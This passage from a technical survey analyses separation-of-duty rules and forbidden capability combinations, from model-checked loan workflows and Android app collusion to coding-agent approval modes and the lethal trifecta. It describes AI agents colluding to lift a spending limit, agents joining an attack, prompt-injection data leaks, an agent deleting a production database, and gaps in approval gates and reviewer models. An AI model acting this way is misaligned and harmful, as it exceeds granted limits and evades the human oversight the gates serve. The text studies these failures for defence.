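Even a perfect guard doesn't stop agent 1 from asking agent 2 to raise the spending limit. To represent this, the two-agent model must also track whether agent 1 has asked, whether agent 2 has raised the limit, and whether spending has passed the original limit. These three additions bring the number of possible states to 128. If agent 2 raises the limit only when asked, four of those states are reachable, one after another.

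| State | Has both capabilities? | Past the original limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nobody | no |
| Agent 1 has asked | nobody | no |
| Agent 2 has raised the limit | nobody | no |
| Agent 1 has kept deploying | nobody | yes |

The invariant holds throughout, yet the company has spent more than its original limit without any person's approval. To catch this, the property must describe the outcome, for example that spending never exceeds the original limit unless a person has approved the increase. The model checker then reports a violation after three steps. The counterexample also suggests a repair, preventing agent 2 from raising the limit until a person approves.

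The rule against holding both capabilities still has some value, because agent 2 might refuse. The model covers the worst case, in which agent 2 agrees. That case is plausible, given how readily the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Rules about time

Engineers often write such properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "now and always afterwards", and F means "now or at some later time". The formulas below also use ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then". Each formula that mentions a user u or an item o must hold for every user and item.

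| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never hold both at once | G ¬(deploy(u) ∧ billing(u)) |
| Never hold both, even at different times | ¬(F deploy(u) ∧ F billing(u)) |
| Never do both on the same item | ¬(F order(u, o) ∧ F pay(u, o)) |
| Never overspend without approval | G (overspent → approved) |

An agent that gives up the deploy capability before it receives billing satisfies the rule against holding both at once. The rule against holding both even at different times forbids this, but it also prevents any agent from ever moving from one job to the other. For purchasing, the rule against one agent performing both steps on the same item, a form of object-based separation of duty, is probably closest to what a firm wants.

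### A bank's loan process

Schaad and Sohr (2006), in *A Workflow Instance-based Model-checking Approach to Analysing Organisational Controls*, checked rules of this kind for a bank loan process. Their earlier model of the process, built with Lotz, didn't represent individual cases in enough detail to analyse delegation.

A preprocessing clerk enters and checks the customer's data. A postprocessing clerk then obtains credit ratings, chooses a bundle of products and prices it. A supervisor has to commit the price if it is above 100,000, and a manager signs for the bank.

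Schaad and Sohr translated this into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. Each fact, such as "user u has role r" or "user u is doing task t", became a yes-or-no variable, and another variable recorded the current step of the process. A loan can start out either above 100,000 or not, and it stays that way, so a single check covers both cases. If nobody can take the next step, the model enters a "failure" state and stays there, so the same model can also reveal separation rules that leave a loan stuck.

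One of Schaad and Sohr's rules forbids a user from having the preprocessing and postprocessing roles active at once. They point out that a user can evade this rule by activating one role after the other, so they propose a stricter formula, G (preprocessing → ¬F postprocessing). This formula stops a preprocessing clerk from becoming a postprocessing clerk later, but it allows the reverse order, which may be possible because their process contains loops. A formula like the one in the table for different times would rule out both orders.

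They also suggest using the model checker to decide whether a broken role rule matters. Suppose one person activates both the postprocessing and supervisor roles. The bank forbids this to prevent one person from both changing a product bundle and committing its price. If the model checker finds no way for that to happen, the violation is "alarming but not critical", and the bank might allow it. This is an argument for checking whether the harm itself can occur, as well as checking the roles.

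Delegation can undermine separation of duty even when the original assignment is correct. When an industrial customer applies for a loan, an independent clerk must verify the customer's data. Suppose Ann has entered the data and Ben, who is supposed to verify it, delegates the task to her. Either the system blocks her and the loan may stall, or she verifies her own work. Sohr, Drouineaud and colleagues (2008) describe the same dilemma when someone delegates a conflicting permission to a colleague who can already prepare the cheque.

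The formula that Schaad and Sohr give for independent verification would miss this case. It forbids Ann from verifying the data only if she entered it one step earlier. But delegation takes a step in their model, so when Ann verifies the data, her entry is two steps back and the formula is satisfied. Replacing "one step before" with "at any time before" would fix this. LTL can express that condition, and they use it elsewhere in the paper.

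Another formula is too strict. It is meant to require a different clerk to do the internal rating if the credit bureau's rating is negative. The printed version uses "and" where it needs "if … then", so it requires the user to be querying the credit bureau at every moment while the rating is negative. Almost any ordinary loan would violate that, so an engineer would soon notice the error, but might never notice a formula that accepts a forbidden sequence.

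The paper gives no state counts or running times, so it is hard to judge how large a process the method could handle. *Security validation tool for business processes* (2011) later presented a model checker for business analysts, who usually can't write temporal logic. As a proof of concept, the tool was integrated into SAP's software for managing business processes.

### Checking the text of a policy

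*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a set of tools for administrators who have a written policy but no model of how people work. Margrave translates policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules, into a form of decision diagram. A decision diagram is a branching chart of tests, such as "is the user a student?", that ends in a decision. Because it covers every possible request, a program can use it to answer questions about all of them without trying each one.

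Margrave can also compare two versions of a policy and show where their decisions differ. Suppose a university lets faculty assign grades and students receive them, and forbids anyone to hold both roles. An administrator then lets teaching assistants assign grades but forgets to extend the ban to them. Comparing the old and new policies would show that a student who is also a teaching assistant can now assign grades as well as receive them.

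*The impact of adding TAs*, a Brown University tutorial on Margrave, works through a faulty change to a policy with a separation-of-duty condition. It reports that a close reading of the differences between the old and new policies reveals most of the errors that checking formal properties would find. This helps administrators who haven't written any properties, though it can't reveal an error that was already in the old policy.

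A logic solver can also search for forbidden pairs, for example by checking whether a policy permits any principal to both deploy and change the budget. Amazon's Zelkova uses a solver this way to analyse permissions on Amazon's cloud, and Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, has similar tools. If the solver finds no such principal, that result covers every principal the policy could describe, but it doesn't cover what happens after an agent uses a permission to change the policy.

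*Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) models a policy in a changing environment and identifies several questions about the policy, written in temporal logic, that a program can always answer.

Alloy is a modelling language useful for rules about roles. Its analyser checks every arrangement up to a size the engineer chooses. With three users, three roles and three permissions, there are 512 ways to assign users to roles and 512 ways to assign permissions to roles, which gives 262,144 combinations. An engineer could check whether any single change by an administrator lets one person complete a purchase alone while every role exclusion still holds. The analyser would find cases like the Warehouse role gaining the payment permission. Many mistakes show up in arrangements this small, but the search would miss any mistake that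 requires four users.

Other researchers start from the diagrams that software designers already draw, most commonly in UML. SecureUML and UMLsec add security rules to this notation. *Comprehensive two-level analysis of role-based delegation and revocation policies* (Sohr, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2012) uses UML and its constraint language, OCL, to analyse policies that combine separation of duty with delegation and revocation.

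### Why models become too large

A model of which agents hold which capabilities contains one yes-or-no fact for each pair of agent and capability. Each added fact doubles the number of possible states, a growth that engineers call "state explosion". With ten agents and five capabilities, the model has 2⁵⁰ possible states, or about a million billion.

Long sequences of changes can also make a policy hard to check. Many companies let local administrators change people's roles under rules such as "you may give someone role 3 only if they already have role 2". An auditor may want to know whether some sequence of permitted changes would give a user a particular role. Unlike Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's general question, this one can always be answered, because the list of roles is fixed. But Somesh Jha, Ninghui Li and colleagues proved in 2008 that it is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE-complete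 problems are at least as hard as any in NP, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

A contrived example shows why checking can be so hard. Suppose an agent may gain or drop role 1 at any time, but may gain or drop any higher role only while it has the role immediately below and no roles lower than that. To reach role 3, it has to gain role 1, gain role 2, drop role 1 and then gain role 3. Role 4 takes eight steps, and each further role doubles the number, so role 20 takes 524,288. A search that stopped after half a million steps would wrongly report that the agent could never get role 20. Confirming the counterexample also means replaying more than half a million changes, whereas a violation of one of Li and colleagues' static policies is quick to confirm.

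Real rules are rarely this awkward, and model checkers have several ways to save work. NuSMV can represent large sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing each state. It can also do bounded model checking, which looks only for violations within a chosen number of steps. This works well for finding short counterexamples, like the single delegation in the deploy-and-billing model, but if it finds none, a longer one may still exist.

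If the agents are interchangeable, the model can record how many have each set of capabilities instead of which ones do. Ten agents and two capabilities give 1,048,576 states when the model tracks each agent, but only 286 when it counts them. Counting doesn't work for a rule about which agent approved a particular payment, because the counts don't identify individual agents.

Engineers also leave out details, which is called abstraction. If the simplified model allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more, a policy that holds in the model also holds in the real system, although some reported violations may be false alarms. A model that omits something the real system can do may pass the check even when the real system violates the policy. Treating a check and a grant as one step is a mistake of this kind, because the model then omits overlapping delegations.

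### The Agent Control Protocol

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a gate that scores the risk of each action an agent requests, then approves the action, refuses it or escalates it for review. Fernandez wrote a model of the gate in TLA+, a language for describing systems, and checked it with TLC, a model checker for that language.

The basic model has two agents, four capabilities (read, write, financial and admin) and three resources, each public, sensitive or restricted. It stops after five requests. Each request can take 24 forms, so there are 8,308,825 possible histories of up to five requests. TLC found no errors.

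This result is weaker evidence than the number of histories might suggest. The main safety invariant is that every approved request scores 39 or less, but the model approves a request only if its score is below 40, so the invariant can't fail. Another invariant requires identical requests to get identical scores, and Fernandez acknowledges that it also holds by construction in this model.

None of the listed invariants forbids a combination of capabilities. In the model, reading a sensitive resource scores 15 and writing to a public one scores 10, so the gate approves both. An agent could therefore read private data and publish it in two requests without breaking any invariant. If Fernandez added an invariant that no agent may get approval for both, TLC would find a two-step counterexample.

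An extended model counts each agent's requests, refuses any more after too many, and makes the agent wait after repeated refusals. These limits target repetition, so they wouldn't stop a leak that takes only two requests. Fernandez ran this model at several sizes.

| Agents | Most requests in total | Distinct states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3,147,864 | 47 minutes | No violations |
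| 2 | 5 | 1,650,024 | 1 hour 8 minutes | No invariant broken; temporal properties not checked |
| 2 | 6 | 27,648,560 | 4 hours 13 minutes | No invariant broken; a temporal property failed |
| 2 | 11 | 4,294,930,695 | 10.5 hours | No invariant broken before the disk filled up |

The runs also differed in the number of parallel workers and other settings, so the times aren't directly comparable, but the growth is clear. In the largest run, TLC ran out of space after writing 584 gigabytes of data and didn't finish searching. Fernandez says that this run verified safety for two agents, but a violation could still exist in a state TLC never reached.

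In the six-request run, TLC reported a violation of the temporal rule that an agent making too many requests must eventually get a refusal. Fernandez attributes this to the model's six-request limit. Two agents could use up all six requests before either had made the four that trigger refusals, and after that nothing more could happen. This explanation seems likely, but TLC ran out of memory before printing the counterexample that would have confirmed it.

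A small limit can also make a faulty system pass. If the model had stopped after three requests, no agent could have made four, and a broken flood rule would have satisfied every invariant. Fernandez warns that "models appear correct because no violations are reachable".

The two-agent runs also showed that, in the states TLC explored, one agent's requests didn't affect the decisions about the other. This lets one agent keep working when the other misbehaves. But if agent 1 reads private data and passes it to agent 2, the read won't affect the gate's decision when agent 2 asks to publish. In a separate experiment, Fernandez found that each agent got exactly two approvals before the gate began to escalate its requests. N agents therefore got 2N approvals, so an operator can get more by starting more agents.

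### Breaking a model on purpose

An engineer can test whether a check can fail by deliberately breaking the model. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, requires this for every invariant in Antahkarana, an open runtime for agents. Each invariant comes with at least one model containing a planted fault, and the software's tests fail if the checker misses the fault.

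One of the models, with 273 reachable states and five invariants, covers an agent that plans its work and calls tools. The agent can't call a tool without a token that allows that particular action, exceed its budget, or give itself authority to write. If it forgets a fact, it must also forget whatever it derived from that fact. It also must not drop an obligation when obligations conflict. Soni wrote five broken versions, and the checker caught them all.

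A related 291-state model covers the machinery that issues tokens and lets a supervisor stop an agent. The checker found the shortest counterexample for each of the model's three broken versions.

| Planted fault | Steps to the violation |
|---|---|
| An action happens without a valid token | 4 |
| An agent uses the same token twice | 5 |
| An agent acts after a supervisor has stopped it | 8 |

This discipline might have caught the error in the loan formula. An engineer would plant a fault in which Ann enters the data, receives the verification task from Ben and then verifies her own work. When the checker reported no violation, the engineer would know to look at the formula.

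Model checking tests only the properties that someone has written down. None of the five invariants for the tool-using agent forbids a pair of capabilities, though the ban on the agent giving itself write authority comes close. An agent with one valid token for reading private data and another for sending a message would satisfy the token rule. The rule ensures that the gate checked each action, but not that it should have allowed both.

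### From the model to the running agent

If a model checker completes its search without finding a violation, it has proved that the model has the stated property within the model's limits, but it has proved nothing about the language model that chooses the agent's actions. Soni leaves out the learned component that scores each action for risk, so the gate could behave exactly as modelled and still approve a harmful action because the score was wrong. Fernandez's TLA+ models omit the parts of the risk score that depend on an action's context and some of those that depend on the agent's past behaviour. Fernandez tested these parts by running the software instead.

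The software may also differ from the model. Soni tries to detect this by replaying logs of the system's behaviour through the model and raising an alarm if a log contains a step the model doesn't allow. In the reported test, the model accepted a million artificial logs of legal behaviour and rejected the one log that Soni had written to include a forbidden action. Logs from real agents under attack would be a harder test. Soni also acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests and that nobody outside the project has graded them yet.

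Replaying logs doesn't check whether the model defines each action correctly. An engineer has to decide, for example, which operations count as "raise the limit". On Google Cloud, an agent can remove a spend cap by moving the project to another billing account. If the engineer treated the move as routine administration, the model checker would find no way past the limit, and replaying a log of the move would raise no alarm. For EchoLeak, the model would have needed to include that displaying an answer could send data out, and for the Hugging Face incident, that installing a package could leave a message.

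An engineer can test part of this list by performing each operation in a trial account and recording what changes. This would probably have revealed the missing spend cap if the engineer had thought to check the cap after moving a project.

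## Measurements of permission combinations in deployed systems

Model checking starts from a description of a system. Researchers can also examine systems already in use, decide which combinations of permissions are dangerous, and count how many users, apps or agents hold at least one of those combinations. Android suits this kind of study because every app includes a file listing the permissions it requests.

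### Checking phone apps at installation

In 2009 William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel published Kirin, a modified Android installer that rejects an app if the permissions it requests match a forbidden combination. Most of its rules describe an attacker's goal and the permissions needed to achieve it.

| Forbidden together | What an app could do with them |
|---|---|
| Read the phone's state; record audio; use the internet | Record a call and send the recording out |
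| Read the precise location; use the internet; start when the phone starts | Track the owner continuously |
| Receive text messages; write text messages | Alter or hide incoming messages |

Enck and his colleagues tested the rules on 311 popular apps from the official Android market in January 2009, and ten failed. Five of these contained functions the researchers considered dangerous. The other five had a plausible use for their permissions. A walkie-talkie app, for instance, needs the microphone and the internet, and might read the phone's state so it can pause during a call.

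Half the alarms were therefore arguably false, but only about 3 per cent of the apps raised any alarm, so a person could have checked each one. The 301 apps that passed matched none of the rules, but some may have been dangerous in ways the rules didn't describe.

### Apps that pool their permissions

Kirin checks each app separately, so two apps could split a forbidden combination of permissions between them and both pass. In 2011, researchers demonstrated this with Soundcomber, a pair of apps that together stole banking details.

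Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming*, searched more than 50,000 apps for groups that could collude. That many apps form over a billion pairs, so the researchers built a quick filter to pick out groups for closer analysis. The filter records which protected resources each app can use and which channels it can use to exchange messages with other apps. A group has "collusion potential" if its apps can together carry out a known kind of attack, every app contributes at least one action, and messages can pass between them.

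The rules refer to kinds of action instead of individual permissions. In Android 4.3, 35 permissions give access to sensitive information and 12 let an app send information off the phone. A single rule against combining these two kinds of action replaces a list of up to 420 pairs of permissions, although someone still has to sort the permissions into the right kinds.

Using the filter, Blasco and colleagues found a large set of real apps that worked together, which they believed was the first case outside a laboratory. All the apps contained the same malicious software development kit, a package of ready-made code that developers add to their products. The apps coordinated by exchanging messages, which increased the effect of the kit's code. The coordination was between copies of one program, and it isn't clear that any of them needed another's permissions.

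The filter is likely to report many harmless groups. It detects that two apps use the phone's shared storage, but not which files they use, so it may treat them as connected when neither reads what the other wrote. It also can't distinguish collusion from ordinary cooperation, such as a photo app that sends a picture to a messaging app. The researchers accepted this because they intended other tools or a human analyst to examine the results.

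### Following the data

In *Collusive Data Leak and More*, Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017) traced private data from one app to another. Their program, DIALDroid, looks for private data that an app reads and puts into a message, then checks what a receiving app does with it. They ran it on 110,150 apps, of which 100,206 were among the most downloaded on Google Play and 9,944 were known to be malicious.

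DIALDroid looks for two problems. In an escalation, the receiving app gets data it has no permission to read directly. In a leak, the receiving app passes the data on, for example to a file or a website. The table gives the results for the Google Play apps.

| What happens in the receiving app | Pairs of apps | Sending apps |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation and leak | 16,712 | 33 |
| Escalation only | 1,032,321 | 62 |
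| Leak only | 6,783 | 21 |

The more than one million pairs involve very few sending apps. One app, which gave prayer times, put the phone's location into a message that any app able to handle plain text could accept. DIALDroid found 1,540 apps that could receive it and reported a problem with 878 of them. Correcting the prayer app would have removed all 878 pairs. Because the number of pairs depends heavily on how many apps accept general messages, counting senders would give a developer a better idea of how much there is to fix.

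The totals also depend on what counts as a leak. DIALDroid counted writing data to the phone's log or to an app's stored settings, though neither necessarily sends the data anywhere. When Bosu and colleagues counted only data leaving by the web or by text message, the 16,712 most serious pairs fell to 325, or about 2 per cent, and the 6,783 pairs with only a leak fell to 19.

On test apps with known leaks, DIALDroid found 22 of 24 leaks and raised no false alarms, while an older tool, COVERT, found 11 and raised 323 false alarms. DIALDroid did less well on real apps. The researchers read the code of ten pairs it had reported, and in five of them the receiving app declared that it could accept a kind of data that its code was not written to handle. On a real phone, such an app might crash or do nothing. With only ten pairs checked, the true share of such false alarms could plausibly be anywhere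 from a fifth to four-fifths.

Even a correctly identified flow may be harmless. In one pair, a navigation app for paraglider pilots put the pilot's position into a text message and another app sent it, which may be what the pilot wanted. Two apps designed to work together could have addressed each other by name, but DIALDroid found no sensitive messages addressed this way between Google Play apps. Bosu and colleagues could not tell whether the developers had intended the flows or had programmed carelessly.

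Malicious apps made up 9 per cent of the sample but sent the data in 52 per cent of the leaks, which suggests that they pass on private data unusually often. It doesn't show that the receiving apps were colluding with them, since many receivers would have accepted a similar message from any app.

### Two cloud permissions that make an administrator

Letting a user both create a program and give it permissions can be dangerous. On Amazon's cloud, one permission lets a user start a virtual machine, and another, called PassRole, lets the user give a machine an identity with its own permissions. Although neither permission appears administrative, a user with both may be able to start a machine that has an administrator's identity and then act through it.

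Counting the users who hold both permissions is easy but overstates the problem. The pair is dangerous only if a powerful identity exists, the user may pass that identity, virtual machines may use it, and the user has some way to control what the machine does. Suppose 200 users in a company hold both permissions, but 170 of them may pass only an identity that writes log files. A scan for the pair alone would report all 200 users, when at most 30 could become administrators this way.

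The same scan can also miss risky users. A user who can edit their own permissions is a risk without a second permission. Another user might hold only PassRole but be able to join a group whose members can start machines. Finding that route means following several steps, which model checkers are designed to do. Ilia Shevrin and Oded Margalit applied model checking to Amazon's permissions in 2023.

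Anyone who publishes a count of risky cloud identities needs to include the rules used to count them. Two companies could scan the same account and accurately report very different numbers if one counted every identity with both permissions in a risky pair and the other counted only those with a complete route to administrator power. A company that sells scanning software may also prefer the rule that gives the larger number. Neither count would show whether anyone had used such a route. An investigator would have to check the account's activity logs for that.

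### Conflicts in accounting systems

Large firms often run purchasing, payments and payroll through one enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. Auditors check it for separation-of-duty conflicts by putting the roles along both sides of a grid and marking each pair that one person shouldn't hold. A program then lists everyone who holds a marked pair.

The size of the list depends on how the auditors count. Suppose Alice has three roles that allow ordering and two that allow payment. An auditor who counts people will report one conflict, while one who counts pairs of roles will report six. If the firm merged her three ordering roles into one, the number of conflicting pairs would fall to two, although Alice could still do everything she could before.

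Some of the conflicts can't lead to the fraud that the grid is meant to detect. Alice's ordering roles may cover only the French subsidiary and her payment roles only the German one, so she can't pay for anything she orders. Or the firm may require a second signature on every payment. A grid that lists only role names would still mark her in both cases.

Conflict lists are drawn from records of who holds which role, so they are not linked to losses. To link them, an auditor would have to go through the ledger and find the people who could both order and pay, then the purchases where the same person did both, and then which of those purchases were fraudulent. A firm might have 400 people who could do both, 30 who did and none who committed fraud that way. Finding the purchases where one person did both is often feasible, because ERP systems usually record who entered each transaction, and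 it would tell the firm much more than the conflict list. It would still miss anyone who ordered under a borrowed password.

These counts are useful for deciding where to look first, but they are a poor basis for comparing firms. I would be especially wary of an "average" number of conflicts given without the grid it was based on.

### Counting the parties an agent needs

For agents, a list of permissions can be even more misleading, because one general tool may produce hundreds of effects. *AuthorityLens*, published in September 2026, therefore counts outcomes. An outcome is a security-relevant result, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, regardless of which tool the agent uses. The study lists 599 outcomes and examines which parties have to take part in each.

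The answer takes the form of minimal sufficient coalitions. A group of parties is sufficient for an outcome if its members can bring it about without anyone else, and minimal if removing any one member would make it insufficient. Suppose a bank has a case handler who requests payments and a reviewer who approves them. Together they can pay a client. With a receptionist added, the group is still sufficient but no longer minimal, because the receptionist isn't needed. If the bank then lets the handler pay clients directly, the handler alone becomes the minimal coalition. The reviewer still has the same job, but payments no longer require the reviewer's approval.

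A k-of-n policy requires at least k parties to approve an outcome. Comparing k with the size of the smallest coalition that can actually produce the outcome would show whether the system meets the policy.

*AuthorityLens* applies this to three coding agents, which write and run software for a user: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode, and Google's Gemini CLI. Each has several modes that differ in what the agent may do and when it must ask. The study covers 13 configurations, and the table shows the main ones. In Gemini CLI's "Model Review" option, a second language model checks the agent's actions.

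| Configuration | One party needed | Two needed | Three needed | Not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 |
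| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 |

Switching Codex to Full Access mostly removes the need for a second party's approval. The agent alone can then produce 279 outcomes that otherwise require a second party, which is the user in Ask mode and a reviewing model called Guardian in Auto mode. Full Access makes only two more outcomes possible, changing a password and activating a group membership.

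OpenCode has a Plan mode for working out what to do and a Build mode for doing it. The same 537 outcomes are possible in both modes, and the agent needs nobody's consent for any of them. A user might expect Plan to be safer because it restricts the usual way of editing files, but the agent can still make the same changes by other means.

Gemini CLI's Plan mode has a similar name but a very different effect. It removes the tool that runs commands, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Someone comparing the two products by their mode names would probably think they were equally restrictive.

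The study reports two averages for each configuration. System Authority is the share of the 599 outcomes that are possible, and Authority Separation is the average number of parties needed for each possible outcome. For Codex in Ask mode, System Authority is 597/599, or 0.997, and Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597, or 1.47. In Full Access both are exactly 1. Authority Separation doesn't show which outcomes need more than one party, so a system could also score 1.47 if it let the agent do every dangerous thing alone and asked permission only for trivial ones.

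### What the counts imply for forbidden pairs

*AuthorityLens* measures outcomes one at a time, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how many pairs an agent could complete alone. The 597 outcomes possible in Codex's Ask mode form 177,906 pairs. In 50,403 of these pairs, or 28 per cent, the agent needs no consent for either outcome. In Full Access, it needs no consent for any pair.

In another 88,722 pairs, almost exactly half, Ask mode requires the user's consent for one member but not the other. Suppose the agent can read a private file without asking but must ask before it sends a message. The user can block the combination by refusing the message, but may not know that the agent has just read the file. A history-based rule could show the user what the agent had already done.

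Nearly all of these pairs are harmless, so the numbers don't measure danger. They also rest on the assumption that an agent could bring about both outcomes in the same session, but the study tested each outcome under its own starting conditions.

### Another holder or another veto

Adding an agent to a system can have two opposite effects. The new agent may be able to do alone what the first agent could already do alone, which *AuthorityLens* calls authority replication. Or the first agent may now need the new agent's consent for something it used to do alone, which is authority separation.

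To tell them apart, the study gives each party a score for each outcome. The score is one divided by the number of members in the smallest minimal coalition that includes the party, or zero if no minimal coalition includes it.

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A acts alone | {A} | A: 1 |
| A or B can act alone | {A}, {B} | A: 1; B: 1 |
| A acts with R's consent | {A, R} | A: ½; R: ½ |

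Adding B leaves A's score at 1, because A can do as much as before. Adding R halves A's score to 0.5. A party's Principal Authority is its average score over all 599 outcomes. The Codex agent in Ask mode scores (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764, and the user scores 0.233.

When the Codex agent starts helpers, each helper also scores 0.764 in this mode. Ten helpers would add ten agents that could each bring about those 318 outcomes alone, and would not add any requirement for consent. OpenCode's helpers each score 0.896, the same as the main agent, although their names suggest narrower jobs and one of them, Explore, is for looking through code. Gemini CLI limits some of its helpers more. Its Investigator helper scores 0.115 without Model Review, and a helper that answers questions about the program scores zero.

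Model Review, by contrast, lowers the agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468 in Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, which rarely prompts the user, and gives the reviewing model a score of 0.450. The agent can then bring about only 11 outcomes alone.

A reviewer can also have power of its own. Codex's Guardian can bring about 134 outcomes alone, 104 of which are reads. These abilities may help it check requests, but they also give it direct authority over some outcomes in addition to its veto over the rest. A firm that wanted an approver that could not act would have to remove these abilities.

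The measure treats a model-based reviewer the same as a human reviewer, whether or not the model is independent of the agent it reviews. Ask and Auto therefore have identical counts, although Ask relies on a human user and Auto relies on Guardian.

### How far the agent figures can be trusted

The researchers read each product's source code and ran the operations in controlled environments with synthetic data. The main risk of error is that they missed a route that makes an outcome possible where they recorded it as impossible, or that lets the agent act alone where they recorded two parties. Such errors would mean the agents have more authority than the table shows, so the number of possible outcomes is a minimum and the number of parties required is a maximum.

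The choice of outcomes also affects the results. Full Access adds only two outcomes because the list contains only two that Ask and Auto rule out entirely. With fifty more such outcomes on the list, Full Access would have looked like a much larger expansion. All 599 outcomes count equally, so reading a harmless setting would count as much as deleting a database. The study allows outcomes to be weighted, but someone would have to choose the weights.

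The figures also apply to particular versions of the three products, which their developers update often. A small change to one tool could move hundreds of outcomes from one column to another, as Gemini CLI's Plan mode shows. An operator would need to repeat the measurement after each update.

### From exposure to harm

These measurements count the parties that hold a permission combination, but not how many of them caused harm. Case reports have the opposite weakness. Dividing the number of reported cases by one of these counts would not give a rate of harm, because the two describe different populations.

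For coding agents, the 279 outcomes that need consent show only where someone must be asked. The researchers supplied the approvals themselves, so they didn't measure how often a reviewer would refuse. They note that people accept most permission prompts. If a user approved every request without reading it, Ask mode would still allow what it allows now, and the counts would be the same as for a user who read every request carefully. An operator could learn more from its own logs by counting how often the agent asked, how often the user refused, and how many approved actions someone later had to undo.

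Reducing a count doesn't necessarily reduce the risk in proportion. Suppose a firm cuts the number of clerks who can both order and pay from 100 to 10, but those 10 handle 95 per cent of the money. The count falls by 90 per cent, but the money that a dishonest or deceived clerk could misdirect alone falls by only 5 per cent.

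## Experiments with forbidden combinations in language-model agents

Most combination rules that developers have written for agents address the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which was behind EchoLeak and the GitHub demonstration. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination the lethal trifecta in June 2025. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he advises users to avoid it entirely.

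His reason is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell which instructions came from its user. He gives the same advice even for products marketed as detecting injected text, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly, and in web security catching 95 per cent of attacks is "very much a failing grade". Vendors usually respond to a reported attack by blocking the route through which the data left. This doesn't protect people who connect tools from several suppliers, because they may create a new route themselves.

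### Any two of three

That October, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned similar advice into a limit. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces it, the rule lets an agent have at most two of three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta intends the limit to last until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval.

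Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that has all three properties because it reads new mail from various senders, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Its developer could comply by having it draft replies for the user to send, or by preventing it from seeing mail sent by strangers.

The two rules differ mainly in their third part. Suppose an agent reads strangers' mail and the user's files, and can delete files but not send anything. It doesn't have Willison's trifecta because it can't communicate externally, but it breaks the Rule of Two because deleting a file changes state. Meta's wording covers a real danger, since an attacker could use injected text to make the agent delete everything.

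A diagram in Conffab's copy labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is harder to defend. Suppose an agent maintains a public software library. It reads bug reports from anyone (A) and can change the code (C), but has no private data. A bug report with hidden instructions could make it insert a back door into a library that thousands of firms install. The harm from this pair alone could be much worse than a stolen inbox.

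The agent has all three properties if a widely used library counts as a sensitive system, as a defender of the rule might argue. But if "sensitive" covers everything an agent could damage, any agent with a harmful form of C also has B. The Rule of Two then bans the combination of just two properties, untrusted input and the power to do damage.

An agent with B and C can also cause harm without any text from outsiders. Replit's agent deleted a production database although nobody had injected an instruction. The Rule of Two doesn't address such mistakes because it is about prompt injection.

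### Why a list of pairs cannot ban only the triple

Many policy languages express bans as a list of forbidden pairs. No such list can forbid three capabilities together while allowing any two of them, because listing any of the three pairs forbids an agent that has only that pair, and listing none of them allows an agent that has all three capabilities.

An agent can have all, some or none of the three capabilities, which makes eight possible combinations. The table shows how many of the eight each rule allows.

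| Rule | Sets allowed | Are all three allowed together? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid nothing | 8 | Yes |
| Forbid only the triple | 7 | No |
| Forbid one pair | 6 | No |
| Forbid two pairs | 5 | No |
| Forbid all three pairs | 4 | No |

In Spera's terms, the trifecta is a minimal unsafe set with three members, so a policy needs a rule with three inputs to represent it.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a written policy. A policy author can name three or more groups of capabilities in one ban, but the compiler turns it into a separate ban on every pair of groups. A ban on the trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication would therefore also stop an agent that reads a stranger's email and the user's files only to write the user a summary. The policy author might not notice until a harmless task failed.

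Other policies deliberately ban a pair of capabilities. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) is aimed at the trifecta, but in its fictional company, an agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. Leaving untrusted content out of the rule makes it simpler to apply, because outsiders' text can reach an agent through many tools, and a tool that is safe now may later return an attacker's text. However, the rule also forbids harmless work, such as emailing a customer a figure from the database when the agent has read nothing from outside.

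A list of forbidden pairs can also be too weak if one permission supplies two capabilities. Reading email gives an agent both private data and text from strangers. An agent that can read email and send it externally has the whole trifecta with two permissions. Both prohibitions Noyan describes involve the database, so neither would stop this agent.

### Before the task, at each call, or in sequence

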